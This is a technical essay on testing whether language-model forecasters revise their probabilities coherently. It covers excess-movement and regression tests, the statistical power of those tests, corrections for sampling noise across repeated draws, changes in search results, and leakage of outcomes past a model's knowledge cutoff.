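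Opposite errors at different times can also cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) examined betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and options on the S&P 500 share index. They found that market prices moved more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted long before the outcome, when each piece of news was weak evidence, and less than it warranted close to the outcome. To separate the two errors, they grouped the data by time left until resolution and regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. A coherent forecaster should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but the markets had a positive intercept and a slope below 1. A tester with enough questions can run the same regression, or at least report X separately for early and late revisions.

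Augenblick and Rabin also ran simulations to compare the power of different tests, meaning how often they detect a real fault. Each simulated forecaster saw 100 clues, each right 75% of the time. The table shows how often three of the tests detected the fault from 100 series of forecasts. The forecasters started at 0.50, except in the last row, where the forecaster updated correctly but started at 0.60 instead of the correct 0.50.

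| Fault | Mean revision | Correlation with previous revision | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Wrong starting forecast | 52% | 6% | 6% |

These results make X a good choice as the main measure, with the mean revision as a complement. But each simulated forecaster received a hundred equally strong clues, which is very different from making six monthly forecasts with one surprising election. Augenblick and Rabin also expect the correlation test to do better when a forecaster overreacts and corrects itself by the next query. A language model could easily do this if it read an alarming article in August and a calmer one in September.

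### From one series to many

We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster from a single value of X. In the example of the two coin tosses, a perfect forecaster has X = 0.125 whenever the first toss is heads and −0.125 whenever it is tails, so half of its series have nearly three times the excess movement of the worked series.

A single series is evidence against coherence only if its movement is extremely high. For a question that starts at 0.30 and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin's bounds imply that a coherent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5. The jumpy interest-rate series has movement of 1.165, and the final step to 0 or 1 would add at most 0.49, so even that series would stay below the threshold for rejecting coherence. Low movement in a single series is never enough to reject coherence, because a coherent forecaster can become certain in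 many tiny steps as time passes and nothing happens.

The test therefore uses the mean of X over many questions. If the N questions are independent and their X values have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√N. The test rejects coherence at the 5% level if the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

With 200 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.15 (it is 0.125 in the coin example), the standard error is about 0.011. To detect a fault 80% of the time, the true mean has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is an excess of about 0.03. The steady interest-rate series has an X of 0.032, so this test would only just detect a forecaster that produced such series on average. The human forecasters had an excess of about 20%. If the average uncertainty reduction is 0.10, an excess of that size is 0.02, and detecting it takes about 440 questions.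 Halving the smallest detectable excess takes four times as many questions.

The calculation assumes that the mean of X is roughly normally distributed, and this assumption can be badly wrong when the movements are small. For example, a perfect forecaster might give 0.02 on each of 200 separate questions about rare disasters, and lower each forecast to 0.01 by midyear unless the disaster happens first. There is about a 13% chance that none of the 200 disasters happens by then. In that case, every X is −0.0096, the standard error is zero, and the test rejects the forecaster at any significance level. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement over all the series is at least 3, and here it is 0.02. Questions that resolve many years ahead may also fall below this threshold.

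The bigger problem is usually that revisions of the same forecast are not independent evidence about a forecaster's habits, so the tester should first add them up into one X per question. The regressions use individual revisions, so the tester should cluster their standard errors by question to allow for any correlation among revisions of the same question.

Questions affected by the same news, such as those that depend on the same election, also tend to have high or low X values together. The expected value of X is still zero for a coherent forecaster, but the standard error of the mean is larger than s/√N. If the questions fall into groups of m, and X values within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 200 questions in twenty groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is about 1.9, which makes the mean about as precise as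 one from 54 independent questions. The standard error rises to 0.020 and the smallest detectable excess to about 0.057.

The tester should group questions before seeing any results, putting together those whose forecasts could be moved by the same event. If a question belongs to two groups, the tester should merge them or cluster the standard errors by both groupings. Augenblick and Rabin cluster by forecaster and by event, since thousands of people were reacting to the same news. With only a few groups, even clustered standard errors are unreliable, so the tester needs more varied questions.

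A tester who computes four statistics has four chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% error rate, a coherent forecaster would fail at least one 19% of the time. Testing twelve coherent models this way would produce 2.4 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), so that each of four tests needs a p-value of 1.25% or less. Holm's method is slightly less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the four p-values are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.300. The first passes because it is below 0.0125, but the second fails because it is above 0.0167. Only the first result is therefore significant, although three of the four p-values are below 5%. Both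 methods work when the statistics overlap, as X and the slope on the current forecast do.

The correction reduces statistical power. At the 1.25% level, the smallest excess that 200 independent questions can reliably detect rises from 0.030 to 0.035. Testers can avoid this loss by naming one main measure in advance, as long as they use the other statistics only for description and don't substitute one of them if the main result isn't significant.

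### Passing without skill

A forecaster that never changes its answer passes these tests when outcomes are left out, and it can still pass when they are included. If it always answers 0.30 and 40% of the questions resolve YES, the mean revision at resolution is 0.10 and the mean X is 0.04, so it fails both tests. If 30% resolve YES, it passes both. A forecaster that always answers 0.50 has an X of zero whatever the outcome, but its mean revision is nonzero unless half the questions resolve YES.

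Wilkinson and Ferro explain why checking forecasts against outcomes can't solve the whole problem. They prove that a series of forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale exactly when the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that each probability matches how often the event happens given that forecast and all the earlier ones in the series. A calibrated forecaster can ignore most of the news, as long as it keeps using whatever information it used in earlier forecasts. The constant forecaster, for example, meets this condition by using only the base rate every time.

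The second way to pass is to copy a market. If the price of a contract that pays out on YES reflects all public information, it is close to a martingale, and so is a forecast series copied from it. Real prices come close. On the betting exchange Betfair, Augenblick and Rabin found 4.6% more movement than uncertainty reduction, and only 1.2% after they removed very small bets. Unlike the constant forecaster, the copier is also accurate, so the tester can't detect it from its Brier score. The tester can instead withhold prices, check the log of retrieved pages for them, or ask questions that no market covers.

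A forecaster that copies last month's market price passes all four tests, because its series is the market's series delayed by a month. But if it answers 0.40 when the market has already moved to 0.60, anyone who can see the current price knows that its next revision will be +0.20. The tests miss this because they use only the forecaster's own past answers, while the martingale property requires that revisions be unpredictable from anything known on the query date. A stronger test regresses the revision on the market price minus the forecast. A positive slope is a fault if the forecaster had access to the price. If the tester withheld it, the slope shows only that the price reflected information the forecaster didn't have.

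Constant answers can pass a coherence test, but the test is still worth running because coherence is necessary for good forecasting, though not sufficient. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies these measures to language models that choose chemistry experiments, and acknowledges that an agent can choose poorly while satisfying the martingale property, or choose well while violating it. A tester should therefore report drift and excess movement alongside the Brier score, and compare that score with what the base rate alone would achieve. For example, the constant forecaster at 0.30 has a Brier score of 0.21.

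Accuracy measures can also miss faults. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from how often teams won from the same position in the past. Augenblick and Rabin describe its probabilities as well calibrated, but over 11,753 games the probabilities moved about 7% too little for the amount of uncertainty they removed. One possible reason is that the method uses only the current state of the game, not how the game reached that state. A stateless forecaster could show the same fault if it fails to retrieve an article it used a month earlier.

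Drift can also be too small to show up in accuracy. If the later forecasts are calibrated, a predictable drift of δ adds δ² to the earlier forecast's Brier score. A drift of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, though a drift of 0.40, as in the steady interest-rate series, would add 0.16. Foster and Stine found that excess movement also had little effect on accuracy in a model that predicts the winner of a basketball game from the score and the time remaining. In 1,161 test games, the model's average movement was 0.377 when it should have been 0.25. Filtering the forecasts reduced movement to 0.253 but improved the mean squared error only from 0.1598 to 0.1589.

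Random variation between answers to the same query also raises X and pushes both regression slopes below zero, so a tester has to measure this variation before attributing these effects to the forecaster's judgement.

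## Separating sampling noise from a change of forecast

Suppose a tester asks a forecaster the same question twice in one afternoon, with no news in between, and gets probabilities of 0.36 and 0.44. The difference is sampling noise. If the second query had come a month later, the tester would have recorded the same two answers as a revision of +0.08. With only one answer per date, a tester can't tell noise from a response to news, and the noise can be large enough to make a coherent forecaster fail the test.

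### Where the noise comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. An early choice can change the whole line of reasoning. For example, one run may start with how often incumbents win and another with the latest poll, and the two may produce very different forecasts.

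Search tools add to the differences between runs. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model research a question independently, each choosing its own searches. They call individual runs unstable. Some miss a key piece of information, some rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, and some produce an outlier by chance.

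In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, Murphy (2026) ran a forecaster five times on whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The probabilities averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20. One run gave 0.28 because it had identified that the site used static map images, which are slow to change. The other four runs missed this. The site did not display the name before the deadline.

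Models also favour certain numbers. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), GPT-4o was asked to state its uncertainty about a correlation as a standard deviation, and it answered 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases. A model with a similar habit when forecasting events would hide some small changes of belief and exaggerate others. Sometimes the prompt imposes the rounding. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos had models rate probability on a scale from 1 to 10, so a change from 0.62 to 0.64 would disappear and a change from 0.64 to 0.66 would look like a jump of 0.10.

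At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, but its answers can still vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and that the result for one request can depend on what else is in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model takes, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

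Hardware also affects token probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token generally varied more with four graphics processors than with two, and less with larger batches. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that keeps the order of the additions constant, but it only helps people who control the servers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that such effects may also matter at higher temperatures, because they shift the token probabilities themselves.

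### How large it is

We can estimate the AIA Forecaster's noise from its Brier scores. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) state in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around that average. If one answer has noise of variance s², averaging K answers should therefore improve the Brier score by s²(1 − 1/K).

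On one set of questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. The difference, 0.0042, equals 0.9s², where s² is the variance between repeated forecasts of the same question. That gives an s² of about 0.0047 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. They also report a single-forecast score of 0.1199 for the same questions, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.08.

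Murphy measured the spread directly by running each model five times per question, using questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The average standard deviation was 0.094 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.105 for Gemini 3 Flash. When these two models kept a structured summary of the evidence during each run, the averages fell to 0.030 and 0.032. The summary slightly increased the spread for GPT-5.4. The prompt included the market or crowd forecast, which probably kept the answers closer together, so a forecaster without it could vary more.

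*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model forecast three times from identical input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses and only 4% between repeated calls. But the 96% partly reflects how much the cases differed from one another. A test of revisions compares answers to the same question, so most of those differences cancel, while the noise remains.

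The measured sampling noise also depends on how much of the forecaster the tester reruns. Aitchison and colleagues did the research for each question once, then drew three forecasts per model from the same fixed prompt. Their draws therefore leave out the variation between searches, which a series of live forecasts would include.

### What noise does to the tests

Let b(t) be the average answer that the forecaster would give on date t if the tester could repeat the query indefinitely. Call this its mean belief. A single answer is then

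y(t) = b(t) + e(t),

where the noise e(t) averages zero by definition. Assume for now that it has variance s² and is independent from one answer to the next.

Each revision adds (1 − 2y(t)) × (y(t+1) − y(t)) to excess movement, X. The noise e(t) appears in both factors with a minus sign, so an answer that is too low by chance makes both factors too large. The product of the two noise terms is 2e(t)², which averages 2s². Noise therefore raises the expected X by 2s² per revision, including the final revision to the outcome. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and 30 daily revisions, the increase is 2 × 0.0025 × 30 = 0.15, which is large given that the uncertainty at the start of a question is at most 0.25.

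The table applies this formula to the measured spreads.

| Forecaster | Standard deviation of one answer | Added to X by 5 revisions | Added to X by 30 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, single run | about 0.07 | 0.047 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with evidence summary | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with evidence summary | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

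Over six monthly forecasts, noise alone would give each of the first three forecasters more excess movement than the 0.02 in the earlier example based on human forecasters.

Noise also makes each revision look like a partial reversal of the last. If the belief never changes, successive revisions are e(1) − e(0) and e(2) − e(1). They share e(1) with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s². Each has variance 2s², so their correlation is −0.5. The effect is weaker when news also moves the belief. If the belief's own revisions are uncorrelated with variance 0.005 and s is 0.05, regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of −0.0025/(0.005 + 0.005) = −0.25.

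The regression of revisions on the current forecast has a smaller bias. An answer that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which reduces the covariance by s², and the noise also increases the variance of the forecasts by s². If the variance of mean beliefs across questions is 0.06, a coherent forecaster has a measured slope of −0.0025/0.0625 = −0.04, which looks like overreaction. Noise can also hide the opposite fault, hardening, in which forecasts become predictably more extreme. A forecaster with a true slope of +0.04 would have a measured slope of 0.96 × 0.04 − 0.04, which is almost zero.

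A regression on the market price minus the forecast is biased in the other direction. An answer that is too low by chance lies further below the market price and tends to rise next time, so the forecaster seems to be catching up with the market. If its mean beliefs differ from market prices with a standard deviation of 0.10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produces a slope of 0.2. Only the mean revision is unbiased, although noise makes it less precise.

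The same problem can affect published tests of overreaction. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had Qwen3-32B forecast artificial series of numbers and regressed its errors (the actual value minus the forecast) on its latest revisions. The slope was −0.456 when past values had no bearing on future ones and −0.260 when each value started from the previous one. They interpret these negative slopes as overreaction. But if each forecast is a single draw, a forecast that is too high by chance makes the revision too high and the error too low. When past values are uninformative, a sensible forecaster hardly revises, and independent noise in its answers would give a slope near −0.5.

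Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. The same model's forecasts of stock returns rose strongly with the previous month's return, a link to the input data that random variation between answers can't create. Fine-tuning on rational forecasts also moved the first slope from −0.456 to −0.073, whereas noise would have kept it near −0.5 unless the fine-tuning had removed most of the noise too. The size of the original overreaction remains uncertain unless the tester averages repeated forecasts or corrects for noise.

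### Averaging and subtracting

The simplest remedy is to query the forecaster K times on each date and use the mean, which reduces the noise variance to s²/K. With ten queries, the 0.15 added to X falls to 0.015.

Even a bias of 0.015 may be too large. With 200 questions and a standard error of 0.011, as in the earlier example, it would make a coherent forecaster fail the test about 29% of the time instead of 5%. Accuracy is a poor guide to how many draws are enough for this test. Alur and colleagues resampled from 50 forecasts per question and found that the Brier score improved sharply from one draw to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen. By ten draws, noise adds only about 0.0005 to their forecaster's Brier score, but that amount enters X twice for every revision, which adds up to 0.028 over 30 revisions.

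*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a kind of averaging that takes less compute. Its forecaster takes the mean of all the numbers the model might have given as its answer, weighted by the model's token probabilities. Forecasts made this way differed by no more than 1% between runs. The method removes the randomness in choosing the final number, but it probably helps less with a model that reasons at length first, because the reasoning will already have largely determined the number.

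The tester can remove the remaining bias by subtracting it:

1. On each date, compute the mean of the K answers and their sample variance v (with K − 1 in the denominator).
2. Compute X from the means.
3. For each revision, subtract 2v/K, using v from the date where the revision starts.

With two draws, the amount to subtract is half the squared gap between them, which is 0.0032 for the answers 0.36 and 0.44. For the regression on the current forecast, the tester adds the average v/K to the covariance and subtracts it from the variance before dividing the covariance by the variance.

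The noise estimate should come from the questions and dates in the test, because noise varies with the forecast. Murphy models noise as normally distributed in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds is about 0.10 in probability for a forecast of 0.50, but only 0.02 for a forecast of 0.05. A noise estimate in probability from a pilot study of close elections would therefore be far too high for questions about rare disasters.

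The noise estimate should also come from the forecaster's final output. Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of the averaged forecast by √3, or about 1.73, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. This improves accuracy, but near 0.5 it also multiplies the standard deviation of any remaining noise by about 1.73, which triples the noise's contribution to X.

### Using separate draws

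The bias in X arises because the same noise affects both the weight and the revision. The tester can avoid it by using different draws for them. With two draws a(t) and c(t) from each date, the contribution of one revision becomes

(1 − 2a(t)) × (y(t+1) − c(t)),

where y(t+1) is the average of the next date's draws. Since the noise in a(t) is independent of the noise in c(t), their product averages zero, and the expected value is the same as for the mean belief.

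Suppose the mean belief stays at 0.40 and each draw is equally likely to be 0.36 or 0.44. For simplicity, assume the next date's average is exactly 0.40.

| Draw used for the weight | Draw used as the starting point | Weight × revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 × 0.04 = 0.0112 |
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.28 × −0.04 = −0.0112 |
| 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.0048 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 × −0.04 = −0.0048 |

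A tester who uses one draw for both purposes can only get the results in the top and bottom rows, which average 0.0032, or 2s². With separate draws, all four rows are equally likely and the average is zero.

Neither draw is a better choice for the weight, so the tester should compute the result both ways and average them. This gives exactly the same X as subtracting half the squared gap from the result for the mean. With more than two draws, averaging over all the pairs also matches the subtraction method.

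Separate draws are more useful in the regressions. To regress the revision on the current forecast, the tester uses a(t) as the forecast and c(t) as the starting point of the revision, which removes the false slope of −0.04. The noise in a(t) still shrinks any true slope by 4%, but the tester can correct this by dividing by the covariance of the two draws instead of the variance of one. In the regression on the previous revision, the tester uses one draw from the middle date as the end of the earlier revision and the other as the start of the later one. The slope still needs a correction for the noise in the earlier revision, but noise no longer makes it negative when the belief is coherent.

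Two draws per date are therefore enough to remove the bias. More draws reduce the remaining scatter, but that scatter is often small. With s at 0.05 and 30 revisions from forecasts near 0.5, noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.03 to each corrected X. The earlier example assumed that X varied between questions by 0.15, so the money would be better spent on more questions than on a third draw.

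### Averaging in log-odds

Some forecasters average log-odds instead of probabilities. Murphy found this slightly more accurate in one comparison. It also reduces the effect of failed runs, which his system records as 0.50. If four runs answer 0.95 and one fails, averaging the probabilities gives 0.86, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.91.

The log-odds average is a problem for a coherence test because it depends on how much the draws disagree. Suppose half the draws in August are 0.50 and half are 0.90, while in September they are all 0.70. The mean probability is 0.70 in both months, but the log-odds average falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If draws tend to agree more as a question approaches resolution, the log-odds average can drift even when the mean probability does not.

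The expected log-odds average also changes with the number of draws. In August, single draws average 0.70, but the log-odds average of a large sample is 0.75, so a forecaster that uses five draws one month and ten the next can appear to have revised its forecast. A tester who wants the mean belief should average probabilities. If the forecaster's published answer is a log-odds average, the tester should treat it as a single draw, rerun the whole procedure for a second, and apply the split-draw method to the two.

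### Noise that repeated draws share

Averaging forecasts reduces only the noise that differs between draws. If the tester retrieves ten articles in the morning and draws ten forecasts from them, all ten forecasts depend on that selection. If the next day's search returns different articles reporting the same facts, that day's ten forecasts can all shift in the same direction.

Suppose the noise variance of 0.0025 consists of 0.0009 shared by all the draws on a date and 0.0016 specific to each draw. Averaging ten draws reduces the specific part to 0.00016, but the shared part stays at 0.0009. Over 30 revisions, the shared part adds 0.054 to X however many draws the tester takes. Subtraction and split draws don't remove it, because it shifts all the draws on a date together and so doesn't affect their spread. Rerunning the whole forecaster for each draw, including its searches, fixes this.

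Temperature zero can make this problem worse. Repeated answers may agree perfectly, yet one irrelevant headline in tomorrow's prompt could change the model's reasoning. The tester would then measure no noise on either date and interpret the difference between the forecasts as a response to news. Rounding can have a similar effect if the model rounds to the same number in every draw. Some variation between draws helps with rounding. If half the draws round down to 0.60 and half round up to 0.65, their mean still reflects a belief between the two.

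An error that lasts from one date to the next distorts X less. If errors on successive dates have correlation r, noise adds 2s²(1 − r) per revision, which is zero when the error never changes. For example, a model that misreads a question the same way every month may have coherent revisions until the outcome reveals the mistake.

Forecasters with memory can have lasting errors of this kind. Goel and colleagues ran independent copies of DeepSeek V3.2 and found that their predictions diverged over time. Extra queries on one date would not reveal most of this divergence, because they all start from the same memory. The tester should run the whole series at least twice from the beginning, taking the weights from one run and the revisions from another.

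Using several models reduces errors peculiar to one of them, but models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors and estimates that three models are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones (the usual formula gives 1.2). Part of that correlation comes from the outcomes, since two models that both answer 0.70 will have identical errors whatever happens. The correlation therefore measures shared inaccuracy rather than shared noise. A tester who averages several models is also testing the combination rather than any single model.

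### A same-day placebo

A placebo test checks whether the corrections work. The tester repeats the queries when there is no news to respond to and analyses the answers as if they came from successive dates:

1. Choose a sample of questions and dates from the main test.
2. On each date, run the complete forecaster several times, spread over a few hours, so that the runs don't all share the same server conditions.
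3. Assign the answers at random to "today" and "tomorrow", with at least two for each. The regression on the previous revision also needs a third group.
4. Compute every statistic exactly as in the main test, with and without the noise corrections.

Without corrections, a placebo revision between single answers should have an average X of 2s², and the slope on the current forecast should be negative. With corrections, both should be close to zero. If they aren't, the draws may not be independent or the code may contain an error. In a live test, news may also have broken during the day, or the search index may have changed. A replay avoids both if the tester holds the news collection fixed.

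The uncorrected placebo is also a useful benchmark. Suppose single answers to a set of questions have an average X of 0.012 per revision in the monthly series and 0.010 in the placebo. The tester can then attribute only the difference, 0.002, to anything that happened between the months, and needs its standard error before interpreting it.

A second version of the placebo changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the articles or the wording of the instructions. If the mean of ten answers moves from 0.40 to 0.46 when the articles are reordered, the forecaster has noise that repeating the same prompt would not reveal. This version is particularly important at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt usually gives nearly the same answer.

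### One draw or the mean belief

Whether noise is a fault depends on what the tester wants to know. A user who queries a forecaster once a day receives the noise along with the forecast. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the user wants an alert whenever the forecast moves by more than 0.10 from one day to the next, the user will get a false alarm about one day in six even if the underlying forecast never changes.

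The single-answer series is also incoherent in the strict sense. If today's answer is 0.44 but the average of ten repeats is 0.40, the next answer will be about 0.04 lower on average unless there is news. Alur and colleagues call this variability undesirable in itself, and *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* uses "incoherence" for two different forecasts of the same event made at the same time.

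A researcher studying how a model responds to evidence will usually want the mean belief. Unstable answers and a tendency to overreact both produce excess movement, but averaging more draws fixes only the first. The two aren't always separate, because some instability comes from how a model handles evidence. In Goel and colleagues' simulations, agents without memory sometimes reasoned from scratch after a weak search result and moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

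Testers should report X for both single draws and the mean belief, along with s, the standard deviation of a single answer. If the deployed forecaster averages K draws, they should also report X for that average, which is the mean-belief figure plus 2s²/K per revision. A single-draw X near zero can be misleading on its own. For example, if s is 0.05, noise adds 0.025 to X over five revisions, which would exactly cancel the −0.025 of a forecaster whose mean belief underreacts to news.

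## Knowledge cutoffs, changing search results and model updates

From one month to the next, a forecaster's search returns different pages, and sometimes the company behind the model changes the model. Noise corrections don't account for these changes, because they only deal with differences between answers to an identical query. The changes can therefore cause a sensible forecaster to fail a coherence test. Leaked answers are a separate problem, since they can allow a poor forecaster to pass.

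### When the search loses an article

The martingale property requires nested information, meaning that each forecast must draw on all the information available for earlier ones. A search engine breaks this condition whenever it stops returning an earlier article. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.50, and its search returns article A on Monday but only article B on Tuesday. Each article points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the outcome. A forecaster that sees only one article should therefore forecast 0.80 if it points to YES and 0.20 if it points to NO.

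If A points to YES, Monday's forecast is 0.80. The chance that B also points to YES is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Article B points to | Chance | Tuesday's forecast from B alone | Tuesday's forecast from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 68% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| NO | 32% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.608 | 0.80 |

With B alone, the forecast falls by 0.192 on average, and anyone who saw Monday's forecast could have predicted this. Excess movement, X, averages 0.115, because there is a 32% chance that the forecast falls by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, and the uncertainty is the same at both values. If article A stays in view, the expected forecast is still 0.80 and X averages zero.

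Either forecast would pass an ordinary calibration check. For example, 80% of Tuesday's forecasts of 0.80 come true. But those that follow a forecast of 0.20 come true only 50% of the time, and those that follow a forecast of 0.80 come true 94% of the time. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of updating, this forecaster has α = 0, the most extreme form of base-rate neglect. A tester can't determine from the forecasts alone whether the model ignored article A or never saw it.

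In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how quickly search results change. Every two days, they queried four commercial search services about 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and stored the results. In the second collection for a question, 71% of the web addresses were new, and in every later collection more than 40% were new. Part of this turnover occurred because a language model wrote new queries each time.

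They then replayed one service's results to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, varying what the model could see from earlier dates:

| What the model sees on each date | Average size of a revision | Relative to the market's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Current results only | 0.084 | 1.24 |
| Keyword search over all results so far | 0.075 | 1.10 |
| All results so far | 0.059 | 0.91 |
| Current results, previous forecast and its rationale | 0.049 | 0.83 |
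| The same, plus the model's own notes | 0.045 | 0.76 |

Keeping the old articles in view made the average revision about 30% smaller, which fits the two-article example. With keyword search, revisions were almost as large as with no old articles. The collection being searched only grew, but the model read only the articles its latest queries returned. Testers who use an archive could run into the same problem.

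These figures are average sizes, so they don't show how much of the change was predictable. Each forecast was also a single draw. Sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would alone put two answers 0.056 apart on average, so noise could account for most of the 0.059. The smaller revisions in the last two rows are not necessarily better, because a model given its previous forecast may stay close to it. Before Norway's central bank decided on interest rates, the notes repeatedly emphasized softer inflation. Forecasts from all four models that Tao and colleagues tested drifted down while the market rose, and the bank raised rates.

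The most direct remedy is a cumulative article file. On each query date, the tester adds the new search results to the file, with the date of retrieval, and the model reads the whole file. The tester deletes nothing and, if a page changes, keeps both versions. This increased the text in Tao and colleagues' replay from 9.5 million tokens to 19.5 million. For a question that runs for a year, the file may become too long to read in full. The tester can then have each month's articles summarised once and reuse that summary unchanged in every later query.

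### A model that already knows the answer

Full recall of the outcome lets a model pass by barely moving, but partial recall has a different effect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* represents it as a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where the honest forecast uses only legitimate information, the outcome is 1 or 0, and w is the strength of the recall. With w = 0.5 and an honest forecast of 0.50, the model answers 0.75 on questions that resolve YES and 0.25 on those that resolve NO. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, so half the recall brings three-quarters of the benefit.

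The formula also shows what recall does to a coherence test. It shrinks every revision by the factor 1 − w and moves the first forecast towards the answer. If the honest series is coherent, w is the same on every date and the series includes the outcome, then the average X is

−2w(1 − w) × p(0)(1 − p(0)),

where p(0) is the honest first forecast. With half recall and an honest start at 0.50, X averages −0.125. Partial recall therefore looks like underreaction, because the forecasts start on the right side and then move further that way. It can also hide real overreaction, which pushes X up. X returns to zero when w reaches 1, so a clean pass could mean that the model remembers nothing or that it remembers everything.

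Testers can use questions from after a model's knowledge cutoff so that it can't recall the answers, but the stated cutoff may be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. By default, it said it didn't know of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that year. When the prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since its training data can't include anything later.

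Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff is not a reliable check for memorised outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd. The models could not have memorised those outcomes, but their training data is more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones.

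A sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about resolved questions, with the outcomes stated in the first copy's documents and omitted from the second's. At the artificial cutoff, the first copy's advantage dropped by 0.052 and the second's by 0.012. The researchers also tested commercial models and found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with earlier GPT-5 models' real-time forecasts. They found no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other models in a comparison with other companies' models, but that test could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

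It also helps to ask every question once without search results, because a model that then does much better than the base rate probably remembers some of the outcomes. In Tao and colleagues' test, no model beat a constant forecast of 0.50 without search results. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved.

Sometimes only the early query dates fall before the cutoff. For example, in a replay, a tester may ask a model trained on data up to March to forecast, as of January, a question that resolves in June. The January answer can already reflect news from February and March. Since the model has that knowledge on every date, its information is still nested and the series can still be coherent. But the revisions from January to March don't show how the model responds to news, so it is best to start the series after the cutoff.

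### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Many replays instruct the model to answer as if the query date were today. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 200 Metaculus questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and about 275 that had resolved after every model's cutoff. With no special instruction, the models scored much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of the difference.

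The newer questions may also have been harder, so the remaining 52% is not a precise measure of leakage. However, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably covered the outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, their scores were close, at 0.23 and 0.21. DeepSeek may have known more of the background as well as some of the answers, but the instruction was meant to stop it from using either.

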